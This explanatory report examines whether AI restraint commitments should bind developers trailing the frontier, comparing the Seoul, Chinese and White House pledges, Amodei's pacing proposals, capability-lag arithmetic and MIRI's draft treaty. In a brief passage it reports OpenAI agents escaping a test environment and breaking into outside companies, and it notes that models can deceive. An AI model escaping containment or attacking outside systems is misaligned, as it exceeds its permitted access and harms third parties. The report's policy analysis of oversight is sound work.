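# Whether AI restraint commitments must bind developers trailing the frontier

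## What restraint commitments are and whom they bind today

A restraint commitment is a promise to test, withhold, slow or stop the development or release of AI systems under stated conditions. A developer piloted the first such company policy in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The promises address two dangers. Misuse risk is harm done by people who use a model for attacks, such as hacking or making biological weapons. Loss-of-control risk is harm done by AI systems that act against the intentions of the people running them. Because both are thought to grow with capability, most promises concern the frontier, the highest level of general AI capability any developer has reached at a given time.

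Only a few companies work at the frontier, and many more are some months behind. If only the frontier companies hold back, the restraint may be temporary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, from the summer of 2026, reports that US companies and policymakers fear that slowing alone would hand the frontier to China, "where open-weight models are closing the gap". An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This fear combines three descriptions (behind, open-weight, Chinese) that fit different sets of developers, so a rule written for one set will miss some developers in the others.

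### Leaders and followers

A leading developer is a company whose best model is at or very near the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples. A follower, or trailing developer, is one whose best model matches what the leaders had months or years earlier. Followers come in three kinds.

Some trailing developers are companies with closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's own service, if at all. Such a company can still refuse a customer, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Others publish open-weight models, which they cannot recall once people have copied them. The main open-weight developers are Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi in China and Mistral in France. The rest are small companies and academic or volunteer groups, such as the research collective EleutherAI, which lack the computing power to train anything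 near the frontier but can modify models that others publish.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a case where all three descriptions apply. The company unveiled it at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 and, as IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* relates, billed it as the largest open model in the world by parameter count. Other cases come apart:

- Amazon is a trailing developer without being an open-weight one: it sells its Nova models through its own cloud.
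- Mistral is an open-weight developer and is not Chinese.
- ByteDance is Chinese, but it has kept its main Doubao models closed.

A leading developer can also publish weights, as OpenAI did in 2025 with a model weaker than its best. And Chinese laboratories could start keeping more of their models closed. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that leaders of Chinese laboratories told visitors they felt no government pressure to do so, but press reports at the time said Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced models.

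### Four kinds of restraint

The mildest promise is to test a model before releasing it. Seventeen Chinese companies made this promise in December 2024. The text, archived as AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), commits them to have specialists attack their own models in search of failures ("red-teaming") before each release or update. In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. The government has kept the details confidential, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by advocates, asked the president in September to publish them. Testing alone delays a release for as long as the tests take, and a developer that dislikes the results may still release the model unless it has promised more.

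That further promise is to withhold release. It usually depends on a capability threshold, a fixed level of ability at which a developer treats a model as dangerous enough to need special safeguards. The best-known recent case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In April 2026, the company disclosed that this model, which it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The developer of a withheld model can still use it and train its successors.

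Slowing applies at an earlier stage, to the training of models and to automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Pacing is the current term for deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. It can be unilateral and brief, as when OpenAI paused training of its own models in the summer of 2026 after its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies. According to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call for a coordinated global pause mechanism in June, after disclosing that its own model wrote more than 80 per cent of its code.

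Stopping means ceasing to develop systems beyond some point. The broadest call for this is an October 2025 statement in favour of a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number of signatories at over 50,000. The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the statement, checked eight AI companies for signatories. Its *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists a handful of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nobody at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and one chief executive, Peng Zhang of Z.ai. His signature does not commit Z.ai to anything, but because Z.ai trails the frontier, it counts against the assumption that followers must be hostile to restraint.

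### Who has promised what

Two of the main documents come from 2024 and two from 2026. The oldest is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced at that summit. Next came the Chinese commitments and "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of AI companies. A copy of the letter's public list of names survives in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The newest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump unveiled on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the executives who signed.

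| Commitment | Signatories | What they promise or request | Leading open-weight developers inside | List of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, 20 by February 2025 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds; in extreme cases, neither develop nor deploy | Z.ai, Mistral | UK government |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17 companies at first | Safety teams, tests before release, data and infrastructure security, transparency, research | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | AGORA |
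| "Pacing the Frontier", 28 July 2026 | 1,134 individuals on the first day | Request that the US government support work on tools for pacing | None as a company; one anonymous Mistral employee | akrolsmir |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee | None of the six named above | Hindustan Times |

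Of the four, only the Seoul text contains a promise that could stop a company's work. Its signatories define in advance the thresholds at which risks would be intolerable, and if they cannot keep a model below those thresholds they will, in the UK government's words, "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Two leading open-weight developers were among the original signatories. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025.

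But signing commits a company to little unless it also publishes a framework, because without a published threshold it has no stated point at which to stop. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted eleven companies with a published framework in early 2025. Seven others had signed without publishing one, including Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. METR's later survey lists twelve companies, adding Nvidia but none of these four open-weight developers. They may have published frameworks since, but as of that survey, these followers had signed the only existing promise to stop without stating when they would do so.

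The Chinese commitments cover more of the open-weight developers than the Seoul commitments do, but require less of them. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the two texts and found much shared language on red-teaming and transparency. He also found that they differ in purpose, with the Seoul text centring on red lines and what a company does on reaching them, and the Chinese text giving more room to data and infrastructure security. The Chinese text's phrase "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" is the only wording that addresses the special position of companies that give their models away, but the text does not specify which measures are appropriate. Companies also promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but do not commit to withholding a model that exceeds them.

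Singer thinks the promises matter more than their wording suggests, since the alliance behind them works under the guidance of a Chinese ministry and its earlier pledges foreshadowed regulation. In July 2025 Chinese research institutes launched a successor framework that, according to Secrss, adds international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treats DeepSeek's absence from this second round as a bad sign, but the absence seems to tell us little, because institutes presented the framework and planned to work with the existing company signatories afterwards. METR's counts fit the article's other criticism much better, that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its Seoul promises.

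"Pacing the Frontier", by contrast, commits its signatories to nothing. They say that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The newsletter writer thezvi, who printed the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, read it the same way.

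The names came almost entirely from the leading developers. Anthropic supplied 533 of the first 1,134, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, together 98 per cent. Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that the total had grown to 1,324 by early August. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI added that it hoped to develop the tools alongside other laboratories "and the open-source community", so at least one leading developer expects to need people outside the leading group. OpenAI had reason to be tactful towards that community, since it also signed a rival letter of the same month, organised by Microsoft, in defence of open-weight models.

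The Accord, a one-page voluntary document, binds the leading companies most directly, but only loosely. Signatories agree to monitor their models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to prevent the models from gaining unintended access to computer systems. An internal team at each company checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document sets no common auditor or single testing method. None of these measures obliges a company to withhold a model or train more slowly. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets the Accord as a turn towards self-policing and away from the government review ordered in June.

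Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony but did not sign. Meta and Nvidia, which have both published open-weight models, did sign, so the Accord is not limited to closed-model companies. At a meeting on 3 December 2026, the signatories agreed to have the internal team and the outside auditor in place by the end of that month, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. CNA lists SpaceX in place of xAI, which had become part of SpaceX.

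Moonshot and Xiaomi appear on none of the four documents' lists, and DeepSeek and Alibaba appear only on the Chinese one. No company on any of the lists has promised to slow down, although slowing is the kind of restraint that the leaders now discuss most and the subject of Dario Amodei's pacing plan at Anthropic.

### What a lag does to a stop

Suppose the leading developers stop at capability level X, and followers reach the same level g months later. This delay, g, is the capability lag. (The capability gap is the difference in score between the best leading and the best trailing model on the same day.) If nothing binds or slows the followers, they reach that level g months after the leaders did, however long the leaders wait, so the stop keeps followers from having X for at most g months.

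Suppose the leading developers agree to stop for twelve months once they reach capability level X, and a follower outside the agreement is five months behind. If the leaders reach X on 1 January, they alone have it until 1 June, when the follower catches up. If the follower publishes its weights, anyone with the hardware to run them has X too. For the remaining seven months, the leaders stay at X while developers outside the agreement have the same capability and, if they can advance without anyone to follow, move past it. The five-month lag is only an illustration, since estimates of the lag vary with the measure used.

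The limit is "at most" five months because the five months start when the leaders reach X, not when they agree to stop, so two months of negotiation would leave three. Followers would reach X on 1 June with or without the stop. The stop lets defenders spend the five months on X alone, whereas otherwise the leaders would by 1 June be five months of progress beyond X, with new dangers to prepare for. This interval is the preparation window, the time between a capability appearing in closed models and its appearing in models nobody controls.

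Withholding release has the same limit. A leader may keep a model with dangerous hacking skills from the public for a year, but if a follower releases a model with those skills after five months, the leader has delayed public access by only five months.

Slowing stretches the interval. Assume that leaders and followers had been advancing at the same pace, that the leaders now drop to a fraction s of it, and that the followers continue at a fraction r. The followers then draw level after

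g / (r − s) months,

provided r is larger than s. A full stop with followers at full speed gives 5 / (1 − 0), the five months already found. Leaders at half speed give 5 / (1 − 0.5), or ten months. A full stop also gives ten months if the followers themselves fall to half speed, perhaps because they had relied on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the leaders have stopped producing stronger models to copy. For the lag to last the whole twelve months of the stop, followers would have to fall to five-twelfths of their old pace. And if an agreement holds both groups to the same speed, r equals s and the followers never catch up at all.

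## The case for binding only the leading developers

If only the leading developers stop, they delay progress at the frontier by at most the time the others need to catch up. That limit doesn't settle whom a rule should bind first, or whether it should bind anyone else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the fullest case for starting with the leaders in two essays from September and November 2026, but he wants the rules to cover other developers eventually. Those who would bind only the leaders mostly want to keep regulation small, and he shares many of their reasons.

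### Reasons to begin with the leaders

Dangers that come with greater capability appear first in the most capable systems. For example, in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that Claude Mythos's hacking skills had shown frontier models to be a threat to finance and critical infrastructure, and that biological risks might follow soon and dangerous autonomy not long after. An agency that monitors the few most capable models will encounter each new danger before it spreads.

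Safety researchers can also learn the most from the best models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that calls to slow AI in 2023 made little sense at the time, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time and models could not yet act as agents or seriously deceive anyone. Today's models can do both. He thinks that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities, alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, researchers would learn less from a follower that repeats what the leaders did last year, and slowing it is less urgent.

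Automated AI research seems to narrow the field further. A laboratory that hands its research to AI systems needs computing power to run both the AI researchers and their experiments, and few companies have it on the leaders' scale. Other developers share the ambition, however. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Amodei's plan, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions posted a five-stage road map to self-improving AI two days before his September essay. Publishing a road map does not show that they have the computing power to follow it, so the premise that few companies do may well hold for now, but it could stop being true as resources change.

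Binding only the leading developers also means that fewer rivals have to trust each other to hold back. Six companies make 15 pairs of rivals, and thirty would make 435. Somebody also has to check every signatory. Amodei's model for this is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the bank, and six such teams are much easier to imagine than dozens. Even so, he expects some forms of coordination to be legally difficult and to need government support.

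A small group is also fragile. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart, so a single defector could soon be ahead of everyone who kept the agreement. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei argues that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, which is why he wants a law. But a follower that never signed anything would endanger the public just as much if it reached the same capability without safeguards.

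Cost is the reason that appeals most to people who dislike regulation. Risk frameworks, audits and reports amount to a tax on compliance, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) puts it, and a law drawn too widely imposes that tax on developers whose models could not cause a catastrophe. Caputo (2025) argues that regulators can find the big developers by tracking the resources they use, and that big companies can best bear the burden. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, complained in remarks reprinted by Freedom Bunker that rules for laboratories with large legal teams let incumbents shut out newcomers. That complaint fits a broad law better than a narrow one. If a rule binds only the leaders, a newcomer has no compliance costs until it gets close to the frontier, though those costs may then be steep.

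Finally, the leaders can start without waiting for anyone. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, and brought in outside evaluators. Amodei hopes that rivals will copy such steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them to join. He says those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice afterward. This may well work among companies that compete for the same engineers, but it seems less likely to influence Moonshot or DeepSeek. Amodei also concedes that a company that leads in order to set an example speeds up the field.

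### What Amodei proposes

Two developments changed Amodei's mind about speed. AI had begun to accelerate AI research, by his account since about the summer of 2026, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies in July. His September essay proposes three steps: evaluators inside each frontier company, coordination among frontier companies in democracies, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He says the steps need not come strictly in that order. The November essay outlines five principles for legislation.

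Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the five regulatory principles proposed by Anthropic's CEO address companies whose models are at or near the frontier. The duties have different triggers.

| Proposal | Developers covered | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| September: embedded evaluators | Anthropic immediately; other frontier companies if governments require it | Being a frontier company |
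| September: democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democratic countries | An agreement, with government support where the law stands in the way |
| September: global coordination | Governments, including authoritarian ones | An international agreement |
| November: risk assessment | Companies at or near the frontier | Starting to train a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it |
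| November: testing and auditing | The same | Training, internal use or release; an authority may block any of these if the risk is unacceptable |
| November: embedded evaluators | The same | Being a frontier company |
| November: waiting period | The same | Having a significantly more capable frontier model and wanting to use it to improve later ones |
| November: pacing | The same | A model passing a capability threshold without matching safeguards |

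The waiting period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and the agency in charge could lengthen it. It is meant to keep people involved in AI research by giving them time to study a new model before that model helps build the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself, with an exception for safety and security work.

Hot Air reports that, for the last principle, Amodei prefers blocking individual models to capping computing power. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and matching safeguards, and he suggests the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for this role. The agency could then hold back any model whose safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities, even if harm was not imminent.

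None of this is in legislative language yet. The bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which leaked in October, is much narrower. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, and could do so only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the bill. In a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi), its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the pacing ideas were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to put them into policy language.

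Experience so far also suggests that checking even a few companies is difficult. In a review of the November essay, thezvi welcomed the promise to embed evaluators, which OpenAI has matched, but found that the laboratories were not showing them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubted that anyone could write a risk-assessment requirement that xAI or Meta could not meet on paper. These are one critic's judgements, and the evaluators had been working for only a few months. But if six companies are hard to check, that is a reason to expect less from keeping the number small, and a stronger reason not to start with sixty.

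Amodei's own figures present a larger difficulty. He would like an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities. He also estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that American leaders are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Restraint by the leaders alone can delay those abilities by no more than their lead, so it could give him at most a year, and probably less.

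The waiting period would also use up part of the lead. If each 90-day wait delayed progress by the full 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead and four would use up a twelve-month one. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. Still, the potential loss of the lead explains why Amodei pairs restraint at home with talks with China and with export controls, which are supposed to lengthen the lead.

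### Regulating companies instead of models

Amodei's evaluators would examine a company's training processes as well as its finished models, so they would be evaluating the company rather than any one product. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) made a general argument for regulating companies a year earlier in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Responding to the dispute over whether the law should regulate AI models or their uses, they propose that frontier statutes cover large AI developers instead.

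Rules about models have become more problematic since then. Most such rules count the arithmetic operations used in training. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York and Illinois use the same figure. The Center for Data Innovation points out that this measure misses much of the computing newer reasoning models use, since they do a large part of it when they answer a question. Developers can also derive a small model from a large one and keep much of its ability. Caputo had warned that the size of training runs would become a poor guide for regulators if companies stopped improving models mainly by enlarging those runs.

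A rule that binds the company still applies after such changes in method. It can also cover work that never becomes a product, including an unreleased model that a laboratory uses for research. Amodei worries most about this kind of work.

But a rule for large companies needs a test of size, and a large company may be well behind the frontier. Anthropic's framework of June 2026, for example, as summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would cover a developer only if its models are very large and it also has annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. California likewise reserves its strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue.

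Amazon trails the frontier but would presumably meet this kind of test. A new developer that spends little but has an excellent model might not, and a volunteer group that modifies someone else's open weights certainly would not. The approach is meant to spare small developers, so it cannot fully address a danger that arises once they have capable models.

### Who would stop at the leaders

LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes industry and government as mostly agreeing that the law should recognise a separate category for the most advanced systems. Several proposals apply only to that category. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A proposal in Lawfare would enrol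 all frontier developers in an industry body with the power to make binding rules. Supporting special duties for these companies is a weaker position than holding that only they should ever be bound, and sponsors of narrow bills do not necessarily hold the stronger one.

The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, comes closest to that belief. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him saying that some of Anthropic's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". His support is conditional and lukewarm, and he was talking about testing and reporting, not a slowdown. The Center for Data Innovation holds a similar view on coverage and argues for it more fully. It wants a legal definition of the frontier that keeps up with the technology, so that the category stays small.

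Ball and Ramakrishnan belong near this group, with the qualification that they would regulate large developers, some of whom trail.

Amodei's June essay calls for mandatory outside testing of every model above a threshold of computing power, including models trained by developers behind the frontier. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The leaked bill sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. Hot Air puts today's frontier models at about 10^27, so a model trained with a hundredth of the leaders' computation could count as a frontier model, which is what Sacks objected to.

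In November Amodei replied to such complaints that the regulation Anthropic supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". "Disproportionately" allows some rules to cover followers too. He would start with the leaders and give them the heaviest duties, test more widely, and rely on diplomacy and export controls for followers abroad.

Most people who would bind only the leading developers are not asking them to slow down, and the most prominent advocate of slowing them down regards that as a first step. The case for starting with the leaders is strong, since nobody needs to wait for Moonshot before putting an evaluator into OpenAI. But anyone who would leave the followers out permanently has to account for the movement of the frontier.

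### A moving line and a fixed one

"Frontier" is a relative term, so a rule that covers only frontier models can stop covering models with a given ability once better models appear, even though the ability is as dangerous as before. This problem is more serious if the rule uses a moving criterion, which compares each model with the best one in existence, than if it uses a fixed capability threshold.

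Suppose a single index measures general ability, models that score 100 can carry out a damaging cyberattack unaided, and leaders and followers both gain one point a month. On 1 January, the best leading model reaches 100 and the best follower is five months behind, at 95. The moving criterion covers every model within three points of the best, and the fixed threshold covers every model that scores 100 or more.

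In January both rules cover the leader's model. By 1 June the follower has also reached 100, but the frontier has advanced to 105 and raised the moving line to 102. The fixed threshold still covers both models. Under the moving line, however, the follower may publish its model's weights without a test, because the model is two points below the line, even though it is as capable as the leader's model was when the rule covered it in January. The moving line passed 100 just after 1 April, so from then on the leader could also have released its own January model freely.

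The result changes if the leaders slow down, because the line slows with them:

| Leaders' pace from 1 January | Frontier on 1 June | Moving line on 1 June | Does it cover the follower at 100? | Does the fixed threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 105 | 102 | No | Yes |
| Half speed | 102.5 | 99.5 | Yes, until 1 July | Yes |
| Stopped | 100 | 97 | Yes, while the frontier stays put | Yes |

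More generally, if the band below the best model is as wide as w months of the followers' progress and the lag is g months, the moving criterion covers a follower that reaches the dangerous level only if the leaders have slowed to w/g of the followers' pace or less, which here is three-fifths. The objection is therefore most damaging to promises only to test or withhold models, which let the frontier advance at full speed. If the leaders slow down enough, the followers enter the covered group and the rule binds them too. But as long as the frontier moves at all, the criterion's threshold eventually rises above the dangerous level, and a developer whose best model is only at that level is no longer covered.

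The EU's AI Act already contains a criterion that moves with the frontier. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but, as the Center for Data Innovation explains, the developer may rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The follower in the example could try that argument in June.

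The American state laws set fixed thresholds for computing rather than ability. If the leader needed 2 × 10^26 operations to reach an ability of 100 and the follower, with better methods, needs 9 × 10^25, the follower's equally dangerous model falls below California's threshold. A fixed threshold does what its supporters want only if it is based on ability, which requires tests good enough to show when a model has crossed it.

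A fixed threshold also gives up some of the advantages of a small group, because more developers pass it each year. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and concludes that the legal definition should move. The projection counts models, not companies, but it implies that a fixed threshold covering only a handful of systems at first would eventually cover many more.

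The two criteria can serve different purposes. A moving criterion suits a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor, because the wait is meant to let people study a system more capable than any they have seen. A safeguard against a known ability, such as attacking a power grid, needs a fixed threshold because it has to stay in force for as long as the ability is dangerous. Amodei's fifth principle uses capability thresholds but applies them to companies at or near the frontier, so much depends on how "near" is defined. If it means within three months, the follower in the example escapes the rule in June, but if it means within a year, the rule covers it.

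Even then, the rule has to bind the follower. Hot Air's bluntest objection to the plan is that an American statute would bind only American laboratories. A better definition of the frontier could bring Amazon, and perhaps a future American publisher of open weights, under such a law, but it would not by itself give the US government authority over what Moonshot trains in China.

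## The case for binding followers as well

The argument for binding Moonshot and every other trailing developer starts with the danger their models could pose. A model that can attack a power grid is no less dangerous because another company built a similar one five months earlier. Defenders may have repaired some of the grid's weaknesses by then, but those repairs would protect it just as well against the earlier model.

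A follower that publishes its weights cannot recall the model. It also can no longer monitor how people use the copies or investigate abuse, as Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open-weight models need a wider margin of safety before release. Z.ai, which wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, is itself an open-weight follower.

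Without a common rule, each company sets its own safety margin. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes how one company may then judge a model too dangerous to publish while another freely publishes a similar one after very little testing.

### One release is enough

Suppose that eight followers reach a dangerous capability level, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of publishing a model with that capability. The chance that any one of them holds back is 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all eight hold back is 0.9^8, or about 43 per cent, and the chance that at least one publishes is

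1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 0.57, or 57 per cent.

If eight companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing a model they should withhold, each will very probably behave well, but the chance of at least one release is about 57 per cent. If the same risk returns with a second generation of models, the chance of at least one release across both generations is about 81 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is invented, so the example shows only how small risks add up.

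Independence is a strong assumption, because followers copy one another's methods, compete for the same users and often answer to the same government. If one authority decided for all eight, and all or none published, the chance of a release would be 10 per cent. At the other extreme, if each were willing to publish only if no other had, there would be at most one release, and the separate chances would add up to 80 per cent.

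A shared government policy that leaves the companies some freedom gives a figure in between. Suppose all eight are Chinese and there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing will restrict the release of advanced models. Each company's chance of publishing would be 2 per cent if it does and 18 per cent if it doesn't. The average is still 10 per cent, but the chance of at least one release is about 47 per cent.

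The calculation also assumes that the eight followers are equally careful. If one has an 80 per cent chance of publishing and the other seven have none, the average is still 10 per cent, but the chance of a release is 80 per cent.

An agreement can be well worth having even if one follower stays outside it. If a rule cut each signatory's chance of a release to 2 per cent, the chance of at least one release would be about 15 per cent with all eight developers inside and about 22 per cent with one ordinary follower outside, compared with 57 per cent without the rule. But the developers that refuse to sign are probably not ordinary ones, and if the one outside is determined to publish, the restraint of the other seven achieves very little.

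### The MIRI draft agreement

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, has drafted a treaty that shows what binding everyone might involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the full text with a commentary on each article. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

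The MIRI team mainly fears loss of control. They define superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and they would halt progress towards it until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries might last a couple of years before somebody else did. They therefore want every country to join the agreement. The United States and China would run it at first through an Executive Council on which each has a veto.

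The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | A complete ban |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Developers report code and data beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve in writing; only listed techniques allowed |
| Less than 10^22 | No report or approval needed |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on a model older than the agreement | A complete ban |

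The last rule covers models that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, but think governments can prevent anyone from improving them much.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in H100s, Nvidia chips for AI work. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government has declared to the agreement's technical body. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

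The threshold is 16 H100s because a cluster of that size, at a good but realistic rate of use, takes about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore reach the monitored range, but reaching the banned one would be impractical.

The 120-day deadline looks optimistic even by the MIRI team's estimates. They think intelligence services can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. In their appendix, governments register clusters of 100 chips by day 100 but clusters of 16 only in the second year.

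New chips would come under supervision at the factory. At the registered sites, inspectors could check what the chips were doing by using cameras, measuring power consumption and rerunning declared tasks. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

A limit on computing would not last by itself, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. So the draft also restricts research that makes general-purpose training more powerful or much cheaper, that spreads training over small scattered clusters, or that improves AI chips. Work on particular uses,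 such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, stays legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 researchers, which Scher and colleagues consider few enough for governments to monitor a good share of them.

The ban applies to models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, a limit well below what frontier models use and below what many followers' models use too. Training DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit. If today's frontier models take about 10^27, the limit is a thousandth of that.

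Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Nobody knows how much computing a catastrophic model would need either, and they think setting the limit too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low. They also wanted a buffer because methods would improve before the agreement came into force, so a model trained at the limit would by then be more capable than one trained with the same amount of computing today. They want to stop before a dangerous model exists because, once one does, governments would have to police the use of models as well as their training. As a precedent for limits below what states already have, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped dozens of large warships.

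A limit this low prevents followers from advancing to dangerous systems. It also makes support for the agreement much harder to win, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. They suggest starting with joint declarations, information exchanges and verification research.

Part of the draft is probably out of date. In August 2025 the team did not think existing models could do much to advance AI research, and they built the agreement around preventing new training. But if AI has been speeding up AI research since about the summer of 2026, as Amodei says, a laboratory could make forbidden progress with models it already has. Inspectors would then have to examine what those models were working on. Scher and colleagues expect this to be more invasive, and it may not be possible at all.

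### Testing every model above a fixed line

Amodei has proposed a much lighter way of binding followers. In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he called for narrower measures instead: tighter controls on advanced chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

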